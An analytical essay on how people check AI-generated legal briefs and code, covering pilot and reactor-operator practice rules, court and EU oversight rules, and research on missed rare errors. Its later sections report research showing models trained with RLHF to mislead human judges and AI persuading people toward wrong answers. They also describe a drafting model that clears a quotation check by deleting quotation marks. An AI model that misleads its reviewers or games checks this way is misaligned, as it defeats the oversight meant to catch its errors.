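Aviation and nuclear power require people to maintain their unaided skills. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) bars airlines from using a pilot who has not made at least three take-offs and landings in that type of aircraft (some simulators count) within the past 90 days. A pilot who falls short must make three more under supervision, including a take-off with a simulated engine failure. Under the standard rules, captains must also pass a proficiency check every year, with another check or a simulator course in between.

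The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has similar rules for reactor operators. To keep an active licence, an operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. An operator who has worked fewer must complete 40 hours under a colleague's direction before resuming normal duty. Operators also take an operating test every year and a written examination at least every two years. The shifts keep operators familiar with the plant but almost never include an emergency, so operators face emergencies in a simulator.

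These rules combine individual duties with structural controls. The licence is personal, and the pilot or operator loses the right to work if it lapses. But the employer has to arrange the rosters and pay for the simulator, and the requirement applies however conscientious people are. It is also easy to enforce, because anyone can count landings and shifts.

However, measures that are easy to count may miss what matters. A pilot can make three landings in 90 days and leave the autopilot on for nearly everything else. In January 2016, the Inspector General of the US Department of Transportation reported that the FAA lacked a sufficient process for assessing how well pilots fly by hand and monitor automation. The agency was also poorly placed to know how often airline pilots flew manually. The audit left open whether pilots had lost their skill after decades of automated flight, but it showed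 that the regulator could not have told if they had.

Nor is there a controlled comparison of airlines with and without the landing rule, and the laboratory studies of pilots tested accountability, not practice.

Van de Sande and colleagues propose something similar for hospitals, with scheduled periods of work or simulation in which the AI is off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. The Polish centres had in effect tried the first part. After AI was introduced, their doctors still did 47% of their examinations without it, but detection in those examinations fell. If AI caused the decline, that much unaided work was not enough to prevent it, and the audits may be the more valuable part of the proposal.

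### What carries over to text and code

A radiologist screening for breast cancer looks for one disease, and a simulator instructor has a list of failures to rehearse. People who check text and code have only partial lists, such as the five kinds of citation error and the catalogues of common security flaws. A firm can drill its staff on these. But a legal brief can also be wrong because it omits a decision that defeats its argument, and a program can do exactly what its author asked and still be a bad idea. A checker trained only on the lists may be slow to notice these problems.

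Doctors also learn, more or less, whether a screening result was right. A laboratory examines the tissue, and a cancer registry records the women who fall ill after an all-clear, which is how Gommers and colleagues could count misses. Coding errors can show up when a test fails or a program crashes, though a security flaw can go unnoticed for years. A misrepresented legal authority may never be noticed. A firm that wants to know its miss rate has to plant errors or pay someone to recheck a sample thoroughly.

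Colonoscopy centres can judge a doctor by how many adenomas the doctor finds, without knowing how many were missed, because the share of patients who have adenomas is fairly steady. Lawyers who check AI drafts can't be judged this way, because the share of invented citations varies from one model to the next. If a lawyer reports half as many errors this year, the drafts may have improved or the lawyer may have stopped looking. Planting a known number of errors in the drafts solves this problem too.

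Stability also affects how long good evidence stays useful. The Swedish trial used a single version of its software, enrolled its first woman in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026. If a trial of a legal drafting tool took that long, nobody would still be using the product when the results came out. Lång and colleagues plan to store the trial's mammograms so that researchers can run newer software on them and compare the results with what happened to the women. Law firms and software companies could do something similar fairly easily by keeping old briefs or programs, with records of their confirmed errors, and testing every new checker on them before relying on it.

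The triage looks like the easiest part to adopt elsewhere. A law firm could have one lawyer read every citation and a second read only those that a citation checker rates as risky. The firm should first find out whether the ratings are reliable enough for this. In Sweden, the software's developers had trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations, and earlier studies had shown that most cancers were in examinations it scored high. The citation checkers in the Princeton test often missed wrong page numbers, so a low risk rating from them would be weak evidence that the page number is right.

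A single firm can't replicate a regulator's power to ground people. The FAA can bar pilots from the cockpit if they lack recent landings, and an airline gains nothing by skipping the practice if its competitors must do it too. Lawyers need a licence, but it doesn't depend on how recently they checked a brief unaided, and most programmers don't need a licence. A firm that sets aside paid hours for unaided checking bears the whole cost now and sees the benefit only when the tools fail.

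## Rules and proposals that assign the duty to check

A court or legislature can remove that disadvantage by making the same demand of every firm. The main rules on lawyers' use of AI set who has to check, which may be the person who signs a document, that person's managers or the organisation that uses the system. They do not require unaided practice or any particular safeguard.

### Rules for the person who signs

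In July 2024 the American Bar Association, whose model ethics rules most US states have adapted, published Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI. As Rovini (2026) explains in *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era*, the association wants lawyers to understand what the tools can and cannot do and to verify the output independently before relying on it. The opinion is advisory, and each state decides how far to follow it.

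Some courts have added their own requirements. The federal district courts in Nebraska and Hawaii require lawyers to disclose AI use and certify that they verified its output, according to Ryan Walter in National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026). The Illinois Supreme Court advised the state's judges not to require disclosure, but several judges in Illinois require it anyway. Sharon Coleman, a federal judge there, prohibits using AI to "draft memoranda". Walter points out that a lawyer could research a memorandum with a chatbot, write it without AI and still cite cases that do not exist.

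Florida has replaced a similar patchwork of local requirements with one rule. The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026) bars lower courts from imposing their own AI disclosure or certification requirements. Since 15 June 2026, anyone who signs a filing in the state's courts, including a party without a lawyer, represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". Judges can punish a false representation with anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. Signers do not have to disclose any use of AI.

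England may take a similar approach. The Civil Justice Council's interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), would exempt routine help such as transcription and spell checking from any declaration. For most other documents, it would be enough for a named lawyer to take professional responsibility, according to Legal Futures' *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements*. For trial witness statements, however, lawyers would have to declare that they had not used AI. This exception makes sense because a statement should record what the witness remembers, and no database can show whether a chatbot has altered it.

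### What a certificate adds to Rule 11

Walter argues that AI certificates add practically nothing, because a lawyer who recklessly files unverified citations already breaks Rule 11, and a second signature changes neither the penalty nor the chance of discovery. *Deutsche Bank v. LeTennier*, which Rovini describes, supports this. A New York appeals court fined a lawyer $5,000 over at least 23 invented cases in five filings. It needed no AI certificate to do so, because a signature in that state already certifies a reasonable inquiry. More than half of the fakes came after the other side had complained about the first ones, and a certificate is unlikely to restrain someone who has ignored such a specific complaint.

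Walter's statistics are weaker than the argument. Walter cites over 1,500 AI errors caught in US filings in three years as evidence that disclosure rules are failing. In the same week, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) counted 1,058 US cases in Charlotin's database, so the larger figure may be a worldwide total. Even an accurate national count mixes courts that require certificates with courts that don't. A fairer test would compare briefs in Nebraska and Hawaii before and after their rules, alongside briefs from similar districts without them.

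Defenders of certificates can argue that signing one at filing reminds people to check. The experiments give this limited support. In the recruiting study by Kupfer and colleagues, people checked more after reading that the AI could make errors, but not after reading that the decision was their responsibility. A certificate that describes invented cases and asks whether the filer has opened each decision might therefore work better than one that asks the filer to accept responsibility. A lawyer who signs even a well-worded form every week may stop noticing what it says. The form should help most with people who represent themselves, since many have never heard of Rule 11, which also binds them.

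Certificates can also make punishment simpler. Under Rule 11, a judge must decide whether the lawyer's inquiry was reasonable, and in some cases whether the lawyer acted in bad faith. Florida's older clause, on whether a document has good grounds, is limited to "the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief", but the new clause on authorities has no such limit. Read literally, the new clause makes the representation false whenever a cited case does not exist, however hard the signer looked. It is much easier to establish that a case does not exist than to establish a signer's state of mind.

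The justices explained that they wrote the sanctions into the rule to avoid doubt about judges' powers once the local orders were gone, not to change those powers. They also left "accurately cited" undefined. The phrase plainly rules out a wrong name or reference, but lawyers could argue about whether it also rules out a correct reference to a decision that does not support the claim. Even when a penalty is easy to impose, it still depends on someone finding the error after it has reached the court.

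### A copy of every cited case

Walter proposes that lawyers submit a folder containing a copy of every case they cite. The court's electronic filing system would compare the folder with the citations in the brief and reject the filing if a case were missing.

This is a release gate that the court controls, so a lawyer could not bypass it by filing directly on the court's website, as they could with a firm's own gate. It would also cover lawyers who work alone.

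An invented case can come with text to attach, contrary to Walter's claim that it could never pass because it has none. When Castel asked for copies of the missing decisions in *Mata*, the lawyers filed text that ChatGPT had written. A system that compared the citations with those attachments would have found a match. Castel attached the fake *Varghese* decision to his opinion as a warning, and according to UNC Law Library, the commercial databases Westlaw and Lexis both added its full text, with links from its citations, before removing it within a few days.

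The court could close this gap only by comparing each attachment with a trusted copy. But a court that has a trusted copy does not need one from the filer, so the folder would mainly be useful for decisions missing from the court's database. The table applies the proposal to the five kinds of citation error.

| Error | Copies and automatic matching, as proposed | What would catch the rest |
|---|---|---|
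| Non-existent case | Stopped, unless the filer attaches an invented decision | Comparison with a trusted database |
| Name mismatch | Stopped, if the software compares both name and reference | – |
| Misquotation | Not stopped | A search for the quoted words |
| Wrong page | Not stopped | Official page numbers, and a search or reading of the cited page |
| Misrepresented content | Not stopped | Someone or something that reads the decision |

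In the earlier brief with ten errors among 40 citations, Walter's gate would catch four, the same as a plain database lookup. But with the text of every decision in the folder, a court could add a quotation search with little extra work. That should also catch the two misquotations, and either of the wrong page numbers if the citation comes with a quotation.

The gate cannot stop a misrepresented authority, because a lawyer can download a decision without reading it, and the judge or the opponent can leave the folder unopened. But the folder saves them the trouble of finding the decision, and an opponent who can open it with one click is more likely to look. Walter presents the idea as a modest safeguard against fabricated authorities, and it is a good one if the court also compares the decisions in the folder with trusted copies.

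### Access for people without lawyers

In response to complaints about the burden, Walter says lawyers must look up their cases anyway and can save each one as they go. If that takes two extra minutes per case, a brief with 40 citations takes 80 minutes longer. A lawyer with a Westlaw account could do it faster, but a tenant fighting an eviction without a lawyer might not manage it at all. About 60% of the US cases in Charlotin's database involve people without lawyers.

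Walter thinks filers could find the cases without advanced research tools. But CourtListener, the free database, had nothing for about a tenth of the citations in the older briefs that Liu and colleagues collected. At that rate, someone relying on it couldn't attach four of the 40 cases, and the gate would reject a brief in which every citation was correct. A rejection on the last day before a deadline could end the claim. A court could avoid this by accepting the brief provisionally and allowing a week or two to supply the missing cases. It would also need clerks to scan and check paper filings, or the gate wouldn't cover people who don't file electronically.

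Liu and colleagues would instead start by having courts publish a free official version of every decision, so that people without subscriptions can verify what a chatbot tells them and automated checkers have something to check against. The checkers also need permission to use the decisions. Canada's CanLII is free to read but does not let AI agents use its database, so open-source citation checkers cannot draw on it. Liu and colleagues also want courts' instructions for people without lawyers to explain invented citations and how to find them. They give the example of New Jersey's December 2024 guide, which does not mention AI.

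Their other proposal is to screen court papers at or before filing. Law clerks already screen some filings from people without lawyers, and software could flag doubtful citations for them. The software would not reject anything, so a false alarm would take up a clerk's time but would not stop anyone's case from being heard. As a precedent, they cite a collaboration between Stanford and Los Angeles County that introduced AI tools to look for defects in default judgments, which courts enter against people who never responded to a lawsuit. That project involves screening actual court papers, but it does not test whether software can screen citations.

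Whether clerks could cope would depend on the number of false alarms. On the earlier estimates, GPT-5 would raise about 12 false alarms in a brief with 30 valid citations, while a plain lookup would raise three. A court that received 50 such briefs a day would have to resolve about 600 false alarms if it used GPT-5, or 150 if it used the lookup. It could start with the lookup and ask the filer, not the clerk, to explain any case the database lacks. It would have to wait for a checker that raises fewer false alarms before screening briefs for misrepresented cases.

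### Duties on supervisors and leaders

Rules for managers are meant to change how a firm produces all its documents, whereas court screening deals with one document at a time. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rule 5.1, partners must make reasonable efforts to ensure that their firm has measures that give reasonable assurance of ethical conduct. Lawyers who directly supervise others have a similar duty, and Rule 5.3 extends both duties to the work of nonlawyers, such as paralegals.

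Under these rules, a partner who did not order or approve a junior lawyer's breach is responsible for it only if they knew of it in time to avoid or reduce the harm and failed to take reasonable action. Much depends on what counts as a reasonable effort. The judge in the Butler Snow case, applying a different standard, gave the firm credit for warning its lawyers by email. Rovini goes further, recommending that lawyers retrieve the original source of every cited case and that supervisors record their approval. The record would at least show which supervisor to ask about a bad citation.

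English judges have put more pressure on managers. The High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025) covers two cases in which judges suspected lawyers of using AI without checking its output. The court held that lawyers who research with AI must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments. Lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research have the same duty, as they would if a trainee had done it. The court said that a public rebuke alone would rarely be a sufficient response to fake material, and that it would probably refer the lawyer to their regulator.

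The judges also said that managing partners and heads of chambers (the groups in which barristers practise) must take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that everyone who provides legal services understands and follows their duties when using AI. At future misconduct hearings, courts can ask whether these leaders did so. Legal IT Insider's *UK High Court issues guidance on baseline expectations for practitioners using GenAI* (2025) reports that the court found plenty of written guidance but held that guidance "on its own is insufficient". The court asked the professional bodies to consider urgently what else to do.

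"Effective" is a stricter standard than "reasonable", and a firm whose lawyers ignored its policy would struggle to call the policy effective. But the judges did not name any measure that would satisfy them, so a cautious managing partner could respond by adding another training module. The questions also come only after something has gone wrong.

One error in *Ayinde* suggests that effective measures would have to catch misstatements of real sources. The claimant's barrister wrote that a section of the Housing Act "requires" a council to house someone who is waiting for a review of its decision, but the section says that the council "may" do so. Checking that the Act and the section exist would not have caught the error, because both do.

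### The EU AI Act's rules on oversight

The European Union's AI Act places the duty to check on organisations. It applies most of its requirements to "high-risk" systems, which include software for ranking job applicants and some systems used in education and border control. Software that helps judges research the law also counts as high-risk, but a law firm's ordinary drafting assistant generally does not.

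The European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies that supply these systems to design them so that people can oversee them. The person in charge of oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The supplier must also enable that person "to remain aware" of automation bias. Few laws mention this bias so directly, but awareness offers little protection. The students in Skitka's baseline experiment knew that their aid could fail and still followed most of its wrong instructions.

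The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor how the system performs, and to keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The organisation must suspend use if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk. These requirements provide much of what is missing when the duty to check falls only on individuals, because the employer has to provide the means of checking. But the article mostly lets the employer decide how to organise the work, and it sets no minimum review time or limit on how many errors reviewers may miss.

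Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera to a list of names. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. Separate verification keeps one reviewer from copying the other, but it does not prevent social loafing, and the same proposed match can mislead both reviewers.

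None of these oversight duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The delay gives standards bodies time to specify how suppliers can comply, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). A duty that already applies, for organisations to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, has been weakened to a duty to take measures to support their learning.

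Suppliers may also lack the information that reviewers need. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank to turn the Act's requirements into questions for companies that build recruitment software. When such a company builds on another firm's language model, it may be unable to get the technical details needed to show compliance. An employer that uses the software may then struggle to oversee it meaningfully, since a recruiter cannot watch for weaknesses that the supplier doesn't know about.

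### Reviewers who take the blame

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that oversight rules can do harm. Green surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require. The policies then make flawed systems look legitimate. An agency can point to its human reviewer instead of showing that the algorithm is good enough to use, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer.

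The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had earlier called a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's analogy, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, even though the operator had little control over what the technology did.

How well the description fits a reviewer depends on whether that person had a realistic chance to find the error. The Butler Snow lawyer who asked ChatGPT for cases had chosen the tool and could have opened every decision, so it is hard to see him as a victim of the system. The description better fits the local counsel in Delaware who received a brief at the last minute, or a recruiter who has to approve hundreds of AI rankings a day.

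Green's argument holds even if reviewers are useful. The doctors who used CORA corrected far more of their own answers than they spoiled, and removing reviewers because they miss many errors would lose the errors they do catch. Green would instead require agencies, before they adopt an algorithm, to show why it is appropriate and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review that justification. Article 26 requires less than this, because an employer must choose competent reviewers but does not have to show that they catch errors.

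### Testing whether a reviewer can disagree

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer cannot in practice exercise independent judgement. They propose testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection they need to disagree. Their perspective piece has no data on how well the tests work, but an organisation could try most of them within a few weeks.

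Time is the easiest to test. If it takes five minutes to open a decision and compare it with the brief, checking 40 citations takes three hours and 20 minutes. A firm that allows half an hour has in effect decided to leave 34 of them unchecked.

Kasneci and Kasneci suggest planting errors to measure detection, as Yin and colleagues do for incentives. If a reviewer finds 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimated detection rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. With 100 planted errors and the same estimate, the range narrows to about 50–70%, but most firms would have to pool results across their staff to reach that number.

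An organisation can check whether reviewers have authority by counting how often they override the AI or refer a case upwards, and how often this changes the outcome. A reviewer whose objections never change anything has no authority, regardless of the job description. Few objections could mean that there was little to object to or that reviewers had learned not to bother, and the planted errors help to tell these apart.

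Kasneci and Kasneci would keep individual responsibility by naming one person who answers for the safety of the whole system. They would also set in advance the failure rates at which the organisation must stop using it. The person responsible could be the manager who decides how long reviewers get for each brief. If the planted errors show that half an hour is too short, the manager can allow more time or send fewer briefs, which the reviewers cannot do themselves.

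## What changes as models become more capable and more persuasive

When a firm changes its model, its managers will have to reassess how long reviewers need for each brief. A better model usually makes fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones are harder to see. It also writes more convincingly and makes drafting easier, so the firm may produce more text. Each of these changes may make it harder for a person with a duty to check to catch errors. Automatic checks are unaffected by some of the changes and useless against others.

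### Why people miss rare errors

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search simulated baggage X-rays for targets. People missed 7% of the targets when half the X-rays contained one and 30% when 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. This increase in misses when targets are rare is called the low-prevalence effect.

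When targets are rare, people seem to give up the search sooner and want stronger evidence before they report one. Experts do the same. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a news item on a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, reports that readers missed 30% of the cancers in a clinical setting but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common. In a screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that turned up more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that turned up less than 0.15% of the time.

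Invented citations could become rarer than that. At GPT-5.1's rate of 6.57%, a lawyer who checks a brief with 40 citations can expect two or three invented ones. At Claude Fable 5.2's rate on Thai statutes, one in 4,940, the lawyer would find one in about every 124 such briefs.

Anyone who types a citation into a good database gets the same answer however rare fakes are, so checking a citation is not quite like searching a picture. Rarity would matter when the lawyer decides whether to check at all, and when the lawyer judges whether a loose description of a real decision is loose enough to be wrong.

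The checking inequality predicts that people will put in less effort when errors are rare. The laboratory finding suggests that they may also miss more errors even when they are trying, in which case a bigger penalty would not fully solve the problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews the remedies researchers have tried. Filming people while they searched, which resembles holding them accountable, improved detection overall but did not shrink the gap between rare and common targets. Forcing people to wait before answering did not eliminate the effect. Studies of adding a second searcher have had conflicting results, and in one by Wolfe's group, the two searchers tended to miss the same targets.

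A database lookup catches the same share of invented cases however rare they are. But most of its flags on a good draft are false alarms, so the person who checks them is also looking for rare errors.

### Planting errors to keep reviewers alert

According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one of the seven remedies Wolfe's group tried helped people find more rare targets. That remedy was to insert bursts of trials in which targets were common and tell people after each trial whether they had been right. It also increased false alarms.

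Airports use a similar method called threat image projection. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns immediately that it was planted, and the software records the result. The airport arranges this control and holds each screener accountable for a personal score. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who find too few planted images to take remedial training and pass a test before they resume work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

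Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets help people find real ones. Students looked for a letter T among L-shaped figures, and a tenth of the 250 ordinary displays contained one. Some students also saw 50 extra displays mixed in, each containing a T that the researchers circled after the student answered. Students found more of the real Ts with the extra displays than without them, and false alarms stayed rare. In a later experiment with 32 people and two possible targets, planting raised the share of real targets found from 68.0% to 75.6%.

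Eye tracking in that later experiment suggested why. People looked sooner at shapes that resembled the target planted most often, but they did not inspect more of the display before giving up. Consistent with this, when people in another version searched for both Ts and Os but the researchers planted only one of the two letters, they improved only at finding that letter.

If this carries over to reading, a firm that plants only invented cases will train its lawyers to notice invented cases, which software can find anyway. It would do better to plant misrepresented authorities, though these take more work to create because someone has to misdescribe a real decision in a way that a careful drafter might have.

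These experiments also used a lot of planting. Becker and colleagues added one planted display for every five ordinary ones. At that rate, a brief with 40 citations would get eight planted ones, adding 40 minutes of checking at five minutes each. Planting fewer may work, but an annual exercise probably would not. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, note that the effect of a burst of frequent targets wears off within a few dozen trials.

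Chen and Howe compared planting extra tumours with adding a second reader, keeping the total workload the same. Volunteers searched for simulated tumours, which appeared in 4% of the test images. In one arrangement, two people read every image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person read each image and spent the time saved on extra images with planted tumours, so that 44% of the images they saw contained a tumour. In the more realistic of two experiments, planting raised both hits and false alarms, and people became no better at telling tumours from harmless shapes. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. Each experiment had only 14 first readers, so a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed.

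A law firm might welcome the trade that Chen and Howe rejected, because false alarms do less harm there. A lawyer who wrongly suspects a citation loses a few minutes reading the decision, while a false alarm in breast screening sends a healthy woman for more tests.

Planted images at airports do not always look natural. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 professional screeners rate 600 planted images from the airport where they worked. After correcting for how the images were sampled, they found that 34% had a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners who learn to spot the fakes may start looking for image flaws instead of weapons. A planted legal citation would be similarly implausible if it cited a series of law reports that does not exist.

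Planted errors that are easy to find also inflate the score. Screeners at that airport found 88% of the planted images, whereas *Individual differences* cites miss rates for baggage screeners as high as 95%. The two figures come from different places and different kinds of test, so the gap between them does not show how much the score is inflated. It still gives a firm reason not to assume that lawyers who find 88% of planted errors also find 88% of real ones.

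### Fewer invented cases, but not with every new model

Errors may not become steadily rarer in the tools people use. In the Princeton experiment, GPT-5.1 invented citations about five times as often as the previous year's best version of GPT-4o, a difference much too large to be due to chance. Liu and colleagues counted a citation as invented if no such case existed or if its name and reference belonged to different cases. They tested free versions of ChatGPT, so the results reflect what a litigant without a lawyer would probably have used rather than the best that AI companies could do.

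The series ends in late 2025. Claude Fable 5.2's result on Thai law is far better, but that test covered sections of statutes, and recalling which sections exist may be much easier than recalling a large body of court decisions. The result is therefore weak evidence about how often the strongest models of late 2026 invent American cases.

The invented cases may also be getting harder to recognise. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark decisions, with a median of more than 500 later citations, compared with 105 for one GPT-4o version. An experienced judge may notice that a supposed landmark is unfamiliar, but failing to recognise an obscure case is no evidence that it was invented.

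### Leiske v. Kidd

A Delaware dispute over the advance payment of legal fees shows how an error can become subtler while a lawyer is correcting it. In January 2026, the plaintiffs' lawyer filed a brief that he had revised with an AI tool. Five days later, the defendants told the Court of Chancery that the brief contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The lawyer admitted the next day that he had not verified the citations, and he filed a corrected brief.

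According to the judge's order in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), the correction removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions. For example, the corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil* for the idea that a company's managers usually have "personal financial stakes aligned with the entities they serve". That idea does not appear in the decision, which concerns the use of company money for personal benefit. When the defendants objected again, the plaintiffs' lawyer replied that his authorities "are real" and supported his arguments. He also complained that the defendants should have discussed the errors with him first, but Will answered that there was nothing to negotiate.

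In the Princeton taxonomy, deleting the quotation marks turned a misquotation into a misrepresented authority. The claim was as false as before, but the easiest check that could have exposed it no longer worked. A plain text search for the quoted words would have caught the first version, while the second had no quotation to search for.

A release gate could encourage the same repair. If a firm's software blocks a brief because a quotation is not in the decision, the quickest way to clear the block is to delete the quotation marks. A drafting model told to fix whatever the software flags might do this hundreds of times a day. The firm can guard against this by reading the decision whenever a quotation fails the check, and by keeping the flag open until someone other than the drafter has compared the new wording with the source.

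The individual duty also failed. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the lawyer who signed the brief chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of the tool. Few lawyers can have known more about the risks, yet he had left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. Will held that a lawyer cannot meet the duty by relying on a paralegal. In November 2026 the court fined him $2,500 but did not penalise the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*. Both times, the errors were found by the opposing lawyers, whose client stood to gain if they read the decisions.

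### Ten times as much output

Suppose a firm files 100 briefs a month with 40 citations each. At five minutes per citation, checking all the citations takes 333 hours, or the work of two or three people. If faster drafting raises output tenfold, checking takes 3,333 hours and about 22 people. If the firm keeps its old team, the lawyers remain answerable for all 40,000 citations but have only 30 seconds to check each one.

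The table compares this with automated checks. It assumes that nearly all the citations are valid, that a person takes five minutes to settle each flag, and that the agents raise false alarms at the rates estimated earlier from the Princeton test. It excludes the cost of running the software.

| Check | Staff hours for 4,000 citations | Staff hours for 40,000 citations |
|---|---|---|
| A person reads every cited decision | 333 | 3,333 |
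| Lookup in a free database that lacks 10% of the cases | 33 | 333 |
| Lookup in a fuller database that lacks 1% (assumed) | 3 | 33 |
| GPT-5 agent, a person settles its flags | 133 | 1,333 |
| Claude Code agent, a person settles its flags | 20 | 200 |

The lookup takes almost no time, but the team has to check the valid citations it cannot match. At the higher volume, checking the citations missing from the free database would take the old team the whole month, leaving no time to look for misrepresented authorities. With the fuller database, the team would have 300 hours left, enough to read three or four of the decisions cited in each of the 1,000 briefs. That is a reasonable use of the time if the lawyers choose the decisions on which the argument depends.

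The terms of access therefore matter as much as the software. Liu and colleagues report that commercial providers routinely charge up to $100 per query. At that price, looking up the 4,000 citations missing from the free database could cost $400,000 a month. A firm with a flat subscription avoids these charges, but a small practice or a litigant without a lawyer may not.

Courts receive this output even if they don't use AI. American federal courts had 633,000 civil cases pending in 2025, according to Liu and colleagues' shorter account. If filings multiply, judges and their clerks will have less time to check each citation, and the parties will have to catch more errors themselves.

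### Answers that are wrong but well argued

A brief is meant to persuade, so when a lawyer asks a model to write one, the brief can persuade the lawyer who has to check it before it reaches anyone else.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) showed how ordinary training can make this worse. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers people approve of. The researchers gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. After RLHF, the models were no better at the tasks, but they were better at convincing the judges. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for questions about a text and 18.3% for programming problems. Nobody had set out to make the models misleading. A mistake the judge misses earns the same reward as a correct answer, so training can favour mistakes that are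 hard to notice.

Those models are now old, and two experiments from 2025 tested stronger ones. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger and colleagues had people take a quiz while either a paid human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to persuade them to choose a particular answer. The model succeeded more often than the humans, whether the answer was right or wrong. When it argued for wrong answers, quiz takers scored lower and earned less. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. Training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompts made them up to 27% more persuasive. When these methods made models more persuasive, they also made the models' claims less accurate.

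None of these participants was checking a legal brief, and the models in the 2025 experiments had been instructed to persuade. But experiments from 2026 suggest that people will accept a wrong answer with little argument behind it. Shaw and Nave's laboratory participants usually accepted one when ChatGPT gave a short justification, and the doctors who used CORA usually did so when one source seemed to agree. Neither experiment compared well-argued errors with badly argued ones, so we don't know how much worse the problem would be with a more persuasive model.

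The threat of a penalty motivates a lawyer to avoid errors, but a lawyer who has been convinced by an AI-drafted brief already believes it is correct. The firm can have a second reviewer see only the cited decision and the sentence that relies on it. This limits the reviewer's exposure to the brief's argument, but also leaves the reviewer with less context.

### Checks that nobody has to find convincing

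Some checks give the same result however well the text is written. The table lists four of them and what a person still has to judge after each one.

| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Database lookup | The cited case exists under that name | What the case decided |
| Text search | The quoted words are in the decision | Whether they mean what the brief suggests |
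| Software test | The program gives the expected result on the tested inputs | Other inputs, and whether the expectation was right |
| Computer-checked proof | The conclusion follows from the stated assumptions | Whether the statement says what people intended |

A computer-checked proof goes furthest in reducing what a reader has to check. A person or an AI writes every step in a formal language such as Lean, and a comparatively small program accepts the proof only if each step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. To rely on the theorem, a reader has to understand its statement and definitions, which may fill a few pages, but doesn't have to read the proof.

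In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents wrote it in 24 days. No human team could have read their output that quickly, but nobody had to read it to trust the steps, because a computer checked them. Neither the volume of the output nor its persuasiveness weakened that check. The work also exposed errors, most of them minor, in published arguments that mathematicians had read and accepted.

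Ordinary software tests offer less protection. If one model writes both a program and its tests, a misunderstanding of the task can end up in both, and every test will pass. A firm can have someone else write the tests from the original request, before seeing the program. This makes the tests independent of the model's reasoning, but they still cover only the cases the tester thought of.

### When the AI checker makes the author's mistakes

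The closest thing to an automatic check for a misrepresented authority is another language model that reads the cited decision. It does not tire and can handle ten times the volume, but it may misread the decision in the same way as the model that wrote the brief.

Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Buying the checking model from a different company may therefore help less as both companies' models improve.

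An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model's drafts misrepresent ten authorities, and the checker normally finds 83% of such errors. If the checker's misses are unrelated to the model's mistakes, about 1.7 errors remain. But if the checker shares the model's misreading of six of the authorities, it finds none of those six errors. It finds 83% of the other four, so about 6.7 errors remain, nearly four times as many.

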